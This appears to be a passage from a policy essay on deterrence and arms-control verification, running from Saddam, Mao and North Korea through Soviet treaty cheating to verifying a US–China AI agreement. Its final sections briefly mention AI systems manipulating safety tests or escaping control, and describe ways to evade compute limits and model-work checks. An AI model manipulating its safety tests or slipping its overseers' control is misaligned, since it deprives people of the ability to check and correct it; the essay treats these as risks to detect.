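Better understanding might not have prevented the war. At one meeting in 2002, most of Saddam's advisers urged him to disclose everything. He answered that nobody would believe Iraq after so many lies, and that the inspectors would just ask for more. He may have been right. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second group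 is correct, the alarming picture of Saddam was more a justification for the war than a cause of it.

### How a rational ruler comes to believe lies

Saddam's secretary told interrogators that Saddam was "like a computer" that made good decisions from reliable information and bad ones from flawed information. By 2003, most of the information he received was flawed. Commanders overstated their readiness because they feared for their lives. His son Qusay boasted that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991. Huwaysh, who was present, said it was a hundred times weaker, and Saddam did not reply. When interrogators asked al-Majid how Saddam treated people who brought him bad news, he answered, "I don't know," which they took to mean that he had never seen anyone bring Saddam bad news.

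A ruler can know that his officers lie and still draw the wrong conclusion. In an invented example, half of an army's divisions are ready to fight, but the commanders are so frightened that they all report being ready. The ruler learns nothing from such a report and should still put the chance that a given division is ready at 50 percent. If he underestimates his commanders' fear and thinks that only half of the unready ones would lie, he will put it at 67 percent, even though his reasoning is sound.

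Saddam used to correct for this by visiting units and asking pointed questions. He largely stopped in the late 1990s because he feared assassination and was busy with other things, including writing novels. The terror that kept people from telling him bad news also made it hard for them to organise against him. A ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion may find that trade-off reasonable, though it hurts him if an invasion comes.

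Fearful subordinates are only part of the explanation. Baram finds that someone usually dissented, and that some dissenters kept their posts. Al-Majid doubted in 1980 that Iran would give way, and Aziz warned in 1990 that the Americans would fight. Saddam heard their objections and explained them away. Before the 2003 war he forbade his military intelligence service to analyse American intentions. In Zagare's terms, he had instrumental rationality, since he chose means that made sense given his beliefs, but very little procedural rationality, since he protected those beliefs from evidence.

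This makes Pollack's description of Saddam more accurate than Mearsheimer and Walt's, but it does not show that threats were useless against him. He gave way in 1975, when his shells were running out, and in 1994, when he faced an American force and remembered the last one he had faced. Both times, he could also satisfy his opponent with a single visible act, signing a treaty in 1975 and turning his divisions around in 1994.

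In early 2003 the American army was just as visible. By January Saddam thought an attack was inevitable, though he expected his forces to hold out for at least a month and keep the invaders out of Baghdad. But this time the United States was demanding that he give up weapons he no longer had, and he had destroyed them in a way that left him unable to prove they were gone.

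## Leaders called undeterrable: Mao's China and North Korea

American officials said that threats would not restrain Mao Zedong four decades before they said much the same about Saddam, and in 2017 they said it about Kim Jong Un. Unlike Saddam, Mao and the Kim family obtained nuclear weapons, so we can compare what they did once they had them with what officials had feared. Mao's and the Kims' reasons are harder to establish than Saddam's, because nobody has captured their private files.

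### Mao's remarks on nuclear war

In November 1957 Mao told a meeting of Communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity or more, but that the survivors would live in a socialist world. He had also called the atomic bomb "a paper tiger", according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. If he meant this, even enormous losses hardly mattered to him, and no American threat could have deterred him.

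Many Americans took Mao at his word. Gady (2017) writes that officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson saw China as extremist and irrational, and thought it could not be deterred. In autumn 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the Saturday Evening Post about "the madness of Mao Tse-tung". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that Alsop assured readers that a "few rather small bangs" could end China's nuclear programme.

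Mao's allies were alarmed too. An article from the Hoover Institution attributes the Soviet Union's sudden withdrawal of military aid to shock at his bravado, though the two governments were quarrelling about much else. If Mao was bluffing, the bluff may have lost him that aid, including a sample atomic bomb that the Soviets had promised but not yet delivered.

Mao had a reason to bluff. He ordered China's nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, and the Americans later placed nuclear weapons on Taiwan. A leader who cannot answer a nuclear threat may try to make it useless by seeming not to care. Nikita Khrushchev gave roughly this explanation to the American envoy Averell Harriman in July 1963. He said that countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest and that China would become "more restrained" once it had them,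 but Kennedy expected it to become less restrained.

### Plans to attack China's nuclear sites

In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". According to one official, Kennedy liked to wonder aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to make China sign a nuclear test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, air attacks, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay wrote in his covering memo that open force was unrealistic, partly because China might sign the ban and then ignore it.

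Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without the Chinese shooting them down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

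By then Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, had studied what China would probably do with a bomb. He argued that the United States could strike China, but China could not strike American territory. If Chinese leaders used their few weapons to cover an invasion, they would risk losing the weapons and much else. He therefore expected them to use nuclear weapons first only if the mainland was under serious attack. But he expected political trouble, because China's neighbours might become more willing to accommodate it. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his forecast that the military problems would be much like the existing ones, including probing operations and "relatively low-level border wars".

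George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China. This was a more careful version of the fear that Mao did not mind losses. It was a good reason to think a small Chinese force might deter the United States, but a weaker reason to think the United States could not deter China, because American forces could destroy far more than three cities.

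Johnson then examined the case for an attack and concluded in April 1964 that it would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. American planners might not know about every site, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In September President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of bombing the sites if war broke out for another reason, and Bundy sounded out the Soviets again, without success. The coming election probably also encouraged caution.

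The intelligence was worse than anyone in Washington knew. The first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Analysts had assumed it would use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou, but there was no such reactor. Robert Johnson had called the Lanzhou plant "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" when it was already working. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

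Supporters of MAIM can cite this episode as a precedent because it shows that a government may seriously consider sabotaging a rival's most dangerous programme. But the United States was much stronger than China, thought Mao might be mad, and still did not attack. Its reasons for holding back would also apply to a Chinese or American attack on the other's AI projects: the attacker might miss important sites, the delay might be short, and the victim might retaliate.

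### What China did with the bomb

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called on all countries to eliminate them. It gave up little by promising this. It had tested one bomb and had no missiles that could reach the United States, so using nuclear weapons first would have been close to suicide. The forces it built later are better evidence of its aims. China kept a small arsenal for decades, and in the 1990s only about 20 of its missiles could reach the continental United States. This force could retaliate against a few cities but could not disarm an opponent. The arsenal has grown quickly in recent years, so this record is weak evidence of China's present aims.

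Burr and Richelson conclude that Mao, despite his cavalier talk, did not launch an onslaught on his neighbours once he had the bomb. The CIA and the State Department had forecast caution, and their forecasts proved far more accurate than Kennedy's and Bundy's fears. But assuming that an opponent will see the danger is not generally reliable. American analysts reasoned similarly about Khrushchev and missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they were wrong. Johnson had an easier task because he was predicting China's general conduct rather than a single decision.

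In *Blasts from the Past*, Francis Gavin calls China in 1964 "a far more terrifying" threat than Saddam Hussein or any later "rogue" regime, and argues that George W. Bush's administration ignored the lessons of the US response. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to consider how to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The committee rejected attacks on China, and its call for an international treaty helped lead to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

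In 1965 some American naval officers still worried that China might fire missiles from a submarine so that the United States would blame the Soviet Union and start a nuclear war with it. They proposed sinking the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

### The risks Mao took

Johnson's picture of a prudent, risk-averse China understated Mao's willingness to fight. In 1950 he sent troops against American forces in Korea when the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none. In 1962 he attacked India. Indian Defence Review's *Why Mao attacked India in 1962* quotes him as predicting that a successful fight would guarantee "at least thirty years of peace". China won quickly, declared a ceasefire after a month and withdrew from much of the land it had taken. The war with India was calculated and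 had a limited aim, and India could not threaten China's survival.

The 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union are harder to reconcile with a cautious Mao. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then but had few ways to deliver one to a Soviet city, while the Soviet Union could have destroyed China. Many historians think Mao wanted to deter Soviet pressure on the border by showing that China would fight back. If so, the ambush backfired, because the Soviets answered with tanks and artillery and, in August, threatened action against China's nuclear forces. Burr and Richelson note that nobody knows whether that threat was serious.

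China's leaders behaved as though the Soviets might attack. In September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport, and in October many senior leaders left the capital for fear of a surprise attack. Border talks opened that month. The Soviet Union's vastly greater strength had not prevented the ambush in March. Mao negotiated only after the prospect of a particular attack became vivid over the summer. He had misjudged the Soviet response to the ambush, much as Saddam misjudged the American response in 1990, but he reacted to the danger once he saw it.

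### A government with a reputation for madness

Mao's reputation came largely from what he said, but North Korea's also came from violence. In 1968 its commandos tried to kill the South Korean president, and in 1983 its agents killed several South Korean ministers with a bomb in Burma. *North Korea and the "Madman" theory* (Denny Roy, 1994) argued that this reputation helped North Korea by making stronger enemies wary, and that it rested largely on misunderstanding and propaganda. *North Korea, Far From Crazy, Is All Too Rational* (2016) reported that political scientists had repeatedly found the country rational, because its provocations help a weak and isolated government survive.

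In a later article, Roy considered three explanations for the provocations: the government is irrational, it needs a constant threat of war to keep support at home, or it wants to deter attack and extract payments and concessions. He found the last most plausible. But fear of attack calls for reassurance, while a wish for concessions calls for firmness, and observers cannot tell from the provocations alone which motive is stronger.

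Two American scholars, Cha and Kang (2018), have a similar disagreement in *Nuclear North Korea*, first published in 2003. Both reject the idea that North Korea is irrational. David Kang thinks others have inflated the threat. North Korea has not tried to conquer the South since the Korean War ended in 1953 and has grown much weaker relative to it, so he sees no reason to expect deterrence to stop working. He favours a more open approach.

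Victor Cha thinks a weak state can still be dangerous. If its leaders expect their position to keep getting worse, they may gamble on violence even at poor odds, because they would lose anyway by doing nothing. In the earlier formula, this is a large loss from holding back. Cha therefore distrusts a long record of peace, since leaders may have kept the peace only because their situation was still tolerable. He supports what he calls "hawk engagement", which means offering talks and aid partly to find out what North Korea wants, and preparing with allies to punish it if its aims are hostile.

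North Korea was arguably desperate in the 1990s, when it lost Soviet support and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. It did not start a war, which strengthens Kang's evidence. Cha could answer that its leaders never thought they were about to lose power, and that foreign aid relieved some of the pressure.

### Predictions of collapse

Many American officials thought North Korea's government would soon fall. John Deutch, then head of the CIA, told the Senate in December 1996 that within two or three years North Korea would either invade the South, collapse or move towards a peaceful settlement. In 1997 most members of a panel the CIA had convened doubted that the government could last more than five years. The government survived the famine, and power passed from Kim Jong Il to his son Kim Jong Un in 2011.

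These forecasters saw an economy in ruins and underestimated how much hardship the government would impose on its people to stay in power. They could make this mistake without thinking the Kims were mad. The mistake affected policy. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors for generating electricity in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, and some American officials later said they had expected the government to fall before anyone had to deliver the reactors.

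Washington also underestimated the Kims' determination to have nuclear weapons. In January 2017 Kim said North Korea was close to testing an intercontinental missile. President-elect Donald Trump replied on Twitter, "It won't happen!" North Korea tested one that July. South Koreans had been less optimistic. *The One Enduring Agreement with North Korea* cites a 2014 Gallup poll in which 85 percent said Kim would never give up his nuclear weapons.

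American intelligence had made a similar mistake about Mao's bomb. In August 1964 analysts wrote that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, although photographs showed a test site that could be ready within two months. The Chinese and North Korean governments both kept paying for their nuclear programmes through famine and isolation. An observer who thinks such a leader is crazy may overlook how well he can organise a difficult project over many years.

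### McMaster and the CIA in 2017

By the summer of 2017, senior American officials were openly questioning Kim's sanity. *North Korea is more rational than you think* (2017) recounts that Nikki Haley, the ambassador to the United Nations, had said, "We are not dealing with a rational person". Trump called Kim a "madman". In August Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wrote that the United States could tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons as it had tolerated far more Soviet ones. H. R. McMaster, who held the post under Trump, disagreed. He asked how "classical deterrence theory" could apply to a regime so brutal to its own people and so threatening to its neighbours. The American Conservative accused him of either misunderstanding deterrence or misleading the public.

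A leader's brutality at home is weak evidence that he cannot be deterred. Stalin and Mao each caused the deaths of millions of their own people, who could not punish them for it, yet the United States relied on deterrence against both. Saddam held back nerve gas from an enemy with nuclear weapons, then used it on rebels within weeks. A threat to neighbours is more relevant, but it shows only that a leader wants something from them, not that he would ignore the consequences of taking it.

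In October Yong Suk Lee, a senior official in the CIA's Korea Mission Center, publicly contradicted President Trump's claim that Kim was on a "suicide mission". Lee called Kim "a very rational actor" with no desire to fight American and South Korean forces, VOA reported. He added that Kim wanted to rule for a long time and die in his own bed, and that Americans tended "to underestimate his conservatism", according to AFP's *North Korea's Kim 'very rational'* (2017). The CIA had misjudged the government's chances of survival in the 1990s, and Lee could not be certain of Kim's intentions, but his description fits the record better than Trump's.

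A leader who wants to die peacefully of old age has a lot to lose, so threats can deter him. For the same reason, he might use his weapons if he thought the United States was about to remove him. Later in October McMaster said that "accept and deter is unacceptable", which implied that the United States might attack first. Joshua Pollack (2017), in *From LeMay to McMaster*, explains that deterrence requires each side to be confident that it could retaliate and that the other side is confident too. Otherwise one side may strike early because it fears losing its weapons. He warns that planners who assume deterrence will fail, and prepare to destroy the enemy's weapons first, may help cause that failure.

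### North Korean doctrine since 2017

Kim stopped testing long-range missiles in 2018 and met Trump three times, but their talks broke down in 2019. He resumed testing intercontinental missiles in 2022. A law passed that September allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons if it judges that an attack on its leaders or its nuclear forces is imminent. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for an automatic nuclear strike. Kim has also ordered the mass production of short-range nuclear weapons. At the end of 2023 he gave up the goal of peaceful reunification and soon described South Korea as the North's principal enemy.

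Both Kang and Cha could find support in this. South Korea says openly that it would strike the North's leaders in a war, and a frightened government could use the threat of an automatic response to deter such a strike. But short-range weapons would also help a government that wanted to seize territory and deter others from retaking it. In either case, the law makes a false alarm more dangerous. Jervis and Rapp-Hooper, in *Perception and Misperception on the Korean Peninsula*, argue that Washington has to understand how North Korean officials see American aims and whether they believe what Americans tell them. If those officials mistake an exercise for an attack, they could start a nuclear war under a policy meant to prevent one.

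In 2024 North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia and sent more than 10,000 soldiers to help it fight Ukraine. The commitment was larger than most observers had expected, and it brought North Korea money and probably military technology. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not easily strike North Korea, so the decision is weak evidence about whether Kim would risk a war with the United States.

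### Deterrence, restraint or luck

Neither Mao nor any of the Kims has used a nuclear weapon, and there has been no second Korean War. Threats may have restrained them, they may never have wanted to attack, or everyone may have been lucky. A Cato Institute essay offers only two explanations for why the nuclear disasters people have feared since 1945 have not happened. Either we are "the luckiest people in history" or we have overstated the risks. This leaves out the possibility that the risks were real and deterrence kept them in check.

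A period of peace is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If the chance of nuclear war with it had been 5 percent every year since then, the chance of 20 years without one would still have been 36 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 82 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two levels of risk equally likely should now put the probability of the lower one at only about 70 percent.

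The peace also can't settle whether American threats have held North Korea back or it never meant to attack, because peace would be expected either way. Withdrawing American troops from the South would be dangerous in the first case, but in the second it would be fairly safe and might even calm North Korea.

To tell the two apart, one can look at what a government does when the threat changes but what it stands to gain does not. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Acheson left the country out of the area he said America would defend. Kim Il Sung, Kim Jong Un's grandfather, invaded that June. After the war American troops stayed, and he did not invade again. This suggests that he wanted the South and that the American presence restrained him, though he also needed Soviet and Chinese support, which he had in 1950 and could not count on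 later. This history is weaker evidence about his grandson, whose country is much poorer than the South and might not be able to absorb it.

Record observes in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* that no rogue state has ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy able to respond with devastating force. Iraq did use chemical weapons on Iranians, Kurds and Shiites, who could not respond in that way, so its restraint against stronger enemies did not come from a general reluctance to use them. North Korea's attacks follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and investigators blamed North Korea, which denied it. Later that year North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. These attacks are hard to explain if the government wanted only to be left alone, but their limited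 scale suggests that it took the consequences into account.

Restraint would be the better explanation if a leader passed up an attack that he knew would go unpunished. Evidence of luck would include a false warning that an officer happened to disbelieve, or an order to attack that never arrived. Most of this evidence is in government records such as Saddam's tapes. Historians have speeches, memoirs and some internal documents for Mao, but almost nothing of the kind for Kim Jong Un.

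The claim that a leader is undeterrable is easier to test than the claim that deterrence has worked. A leader who wants to attack and ignores the threat of punishment would attack when he had the chance, and would not back down when threatened. Mao's retreat in 1969 counts against calling him undeterrable. Kim's record also counts against calling him that, unless he never wanted a war, in which case the United States did not need to deter him from starting one.

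## Would a distrusted rival keep an agreement?

A leader whom threats can restrain may still sign a treaty and secretly break it, as advocates of racing expect China to do. But governments do not have to take a rival's compliance on trust, because they can verify it through inspection, monitoring or intelligence. Some past agreements included thorough checks and others had none.

### The biological weapons treaty

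In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty against them that included inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators took out both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971 Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme, which would use the new methods of genetic engineering. They had therefore already decided to violate the Biological Weapons Convention when the two countries signed it in April 1972.

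Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. The institutes used layers of cover stories. They told local people that they did civilian research, which was true of about 15 percent of their work. They told staff with some clearance that they were developing defences against American germ weapons. Very few people learned that the weapons were for attack. Slides from CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, report that only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute, had the clearance to know this.

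American intelligence missed the scale of the Soviet programme partly because a germ weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory from outside. Satellites photographed a suspected test site on an island in the Aral Sea, but could not show what happened inside laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and accused American diplomats who pressed them of harming the treaty.

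By the 1980s American agencies had identified at least seven military facilities and suspected that the Soviets were engineering new germs. The agencies were right, but many officials did not believe them. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". Britain and the United States had given up their own biological weapons, and their officials assumed, by mirror-imaging, that another country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones either.

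Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and added much more. Visits to Soviet sites confirmed their main charge. Defectors can exaggerate, though, and Leitenberg found no evidence for the germ-carrying intercontinental missiles that Alibek described.

The violation continued after it was exposed. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to dismiss the officials responsible, but he kept them on. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in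 2014.

### Whether Moscow thought Washington was cheating

KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet programme that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, considers distrust of Nixon's announcement an important influence on Soviet decisions. He thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have passed this on.

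American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States had kept a secret programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the deception may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Leitenberg concluded from his own interviews that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, but they begin some 15 years after the decision.

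Some supporters of the programme had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, which Soviet governments had suppressed for decades. He reportedly said that party leaders would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". As with Soviet missiles, people inside the system gained from the build-up regardless of what the Americans did.

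We cannot say how much of the Soviet fear of American cheating was sincere. But without inspections, even a Soviet official who wanted to comply could not confirm that the Americans were complying. As late as 1990, the party secretary for the defence industry told Gorbachev in a memorandum that the United States was "doing it also". Inspections in both countries could have exposed Soviet cheating and deprived its defenders of this excuse.

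### What inspectors changed

Smithson uses Iraq as evidence that a ban on germ weapons can be verified, which many governments have concluded is impossible. Iraq's biological programme employed about 500 people, a tiny fraction of the Soviet number. United Nations inspectors began work there in 1991, and by 1995 they had found enough evidence to make Iraq admit that it had produced germ weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war and could hardly refuse the inspectors entry, whereas the United States and China would each have to agree to inspections.

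The Soviet Union agreed to inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed in December 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). NATO reports that by the 1991 deadline the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

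According to Smithson, Gorbachev also approved a billion-dollar, five-year plan for biological weapons in 1987. He was preparing to keep an agreement on missiles while breaking one on biological weapons, so a general judgement of his trustworthiness would have been misleading. Inspections were probably one reason for the difference. Missiles are also much harder to hide than germs, and the military may have resisted him less on missiles.

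Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains how Russia disguised the tests. It fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Then it fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

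The United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. For years Russia denied that the missile existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today*. After the United States named the missile, Russia said its range was less than 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, and in January 2019 it offered to demonstrate the missile's range if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, and withdrew from the treaty that August.

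American intelligence detected this violation after inspections had ended but before Russia deployed the missile in late 2016. The treaty failed because the two governments could not agree on what had happened or on a remedy, but they had already destroyed thousands of missiles under it. An AI agreement that lasted ten years and then collapsed might also be worth having, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

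### The 2015 pledge on hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement had no inspectors, and it did not ban ordinary spying on governments.

The best figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 suspected Chinese groups. FireEye counted more than 70 successful break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Nearly half of the fall came before the pledge. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American indictments and sanctions. Pressure of this kind may have produced both the decline and the pledge.

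The hacking never stopped completely. Thirteen Chinese groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so the decline may have looked larger than it was because hackers had become better at avoiding detection.

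By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying that China had gone "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He said Chinese behaviour had worsened over the past year (C4ISRNET, 2018), but also that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since the agreement (Reuters, *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal*, 2018). The cybersecurity specialist James Lewis rejected a similar accusation by the US trade office and told Inside Cybersecurity that most people thought the deal was holding.

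The Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that Beijing always meant to keep hacking and only wanted to stop getting caught. Another possibility is that Beijing complied while it expected sanctions, then saw less to lose once relations soured over trade. Either way, the pledge is poor support for an AI agreement that relies on China's word, and better evidence that China changes its behaviour when others can identify violations and punish them.

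### What an AI agreement would have to check

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. It assumes that the parties do not trust each other.

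The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered it. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

| What to check | Proposed methods | Main gap |
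|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tracking sales from the few manufacturers; mandatory reporting | Chips that buyers hid or smuggled before the count began |
| Data centres | Intelligence, power use, whistleblowers, inspections at short notice | Many small sites |
| Training runs | Inspectors with access to the chips; later, tamper-resistant devices on them | Distinguishing permitted from forbidden uses without exposing secrets |
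| Algorithmic progress | Legal bans on some research, backed by several kinds of checks | Small teams whose work leaves little to see |

Like missiles, chips and data centres are expensive, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Supermicro case suggests that smuggling would make the first count of chips hard. But a secret project would have to keep its chips powered and cooled for months, giving investigators several chances to find it.

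A rival could hide some computing power in clusters that stay within the 16-chip limit. If each chip performs a thousand trillion useful operations per second, one hidden cluster of 16 would take about a week to pass the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the banned level. A hundred clusters working together perfectly could reach the banned level in a week. They would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, a small sum for a government. In practice, the links between sites would slow them down, and each extra site would make discovery more likely.

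Research on algorithms is more like the Soviet biological programme. It can take place in an ordinary office, much of it has harmless uses, and only a few people may know what it is for. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit on training. If efficiency doubled every year (an invented rate), then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computation. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the limits, but the parties would first have to notice the progress.

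Inspectors who monitored chips would catch some of this research, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But Scher and colleagues propose to begin by checking whether chips are training new models or only running existing ones. An existing model helping to design its successor would pass this check. To catch it, inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, and companies and armed forces have good reason to keep that secret.

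Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They also concede that governments lacked the political will for it, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

So far the two governments have agreed only on much smaller steps. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could easily check the other's command system, but both may keep to the statement anyway because neither gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the statement is little evidence of whether either would keep a promise that went against its interests.

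Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) presents the channel as agreed, but Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only that they would continue a dialogue on AI and discuss how to notify each other about incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Such a channel could still be useful between governments that distrust each other, because a warning about an AI that has escaped control helps both.

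They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Washington had tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

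### Can a deal work without trust?

People who think distrust will defeat a deal can argue that the Soviet case is the relevant one. CISSM concludes from it that a state can successfully cheat on a major arms treaty for 18 years if there is no verification, and that agencies in a secretive government may lie even to their own leaders. Xi could therefore sign an AI agreement sincerely and still fail to enforce it, as Yeltsin failed to enforce his decree against biological weapons. The United States could have the same problem, since the FBI and the Army deceived Moscow about germ weapons without telling the White House.

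Countries would also have to detect cheating on an AI agreement much faster. After noticing suspicious Russian activity, the United States took about six years to publicly accuse Russia and five more to leave the treaty. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, the race could be over before anyone made a formal complaint.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, the former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that a pact can work without trust. She would start with catastrophes that neither government wants and leave aside surveillance, censorship and military uses, on which they are unlikely to agree soon. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, trying harder to manipulate safety tests, or using unusual amounts of computing power. If these signs appeared faster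 than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

The argument about motives is persuasive, because a government does not need goodwill to want to avoid a disaster on its own territory. The warning signs are harder to defend. Russia and the United States spent years disputing how far a missile could fly, which is a simpler question than how much research an AI does by itself. A pact would need either a neutral body to make the measurements or a rule that work stops while the parties argue.

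How quickly inspectors must find a violation depends on who is ahead. If the United States stopped while leading by seven months, and China secretly continued at the pace the Americans had been setting, China would need about seven months to catch up. If inspectors found the project within three months, the United States would still be ahead, although China could catch up sooner if it stole American models or progressed faster. China would have no such margin, because secret American work would widen the gap from the first day. Beijing would therefore have good reason to demand closer inspection than Washington does.

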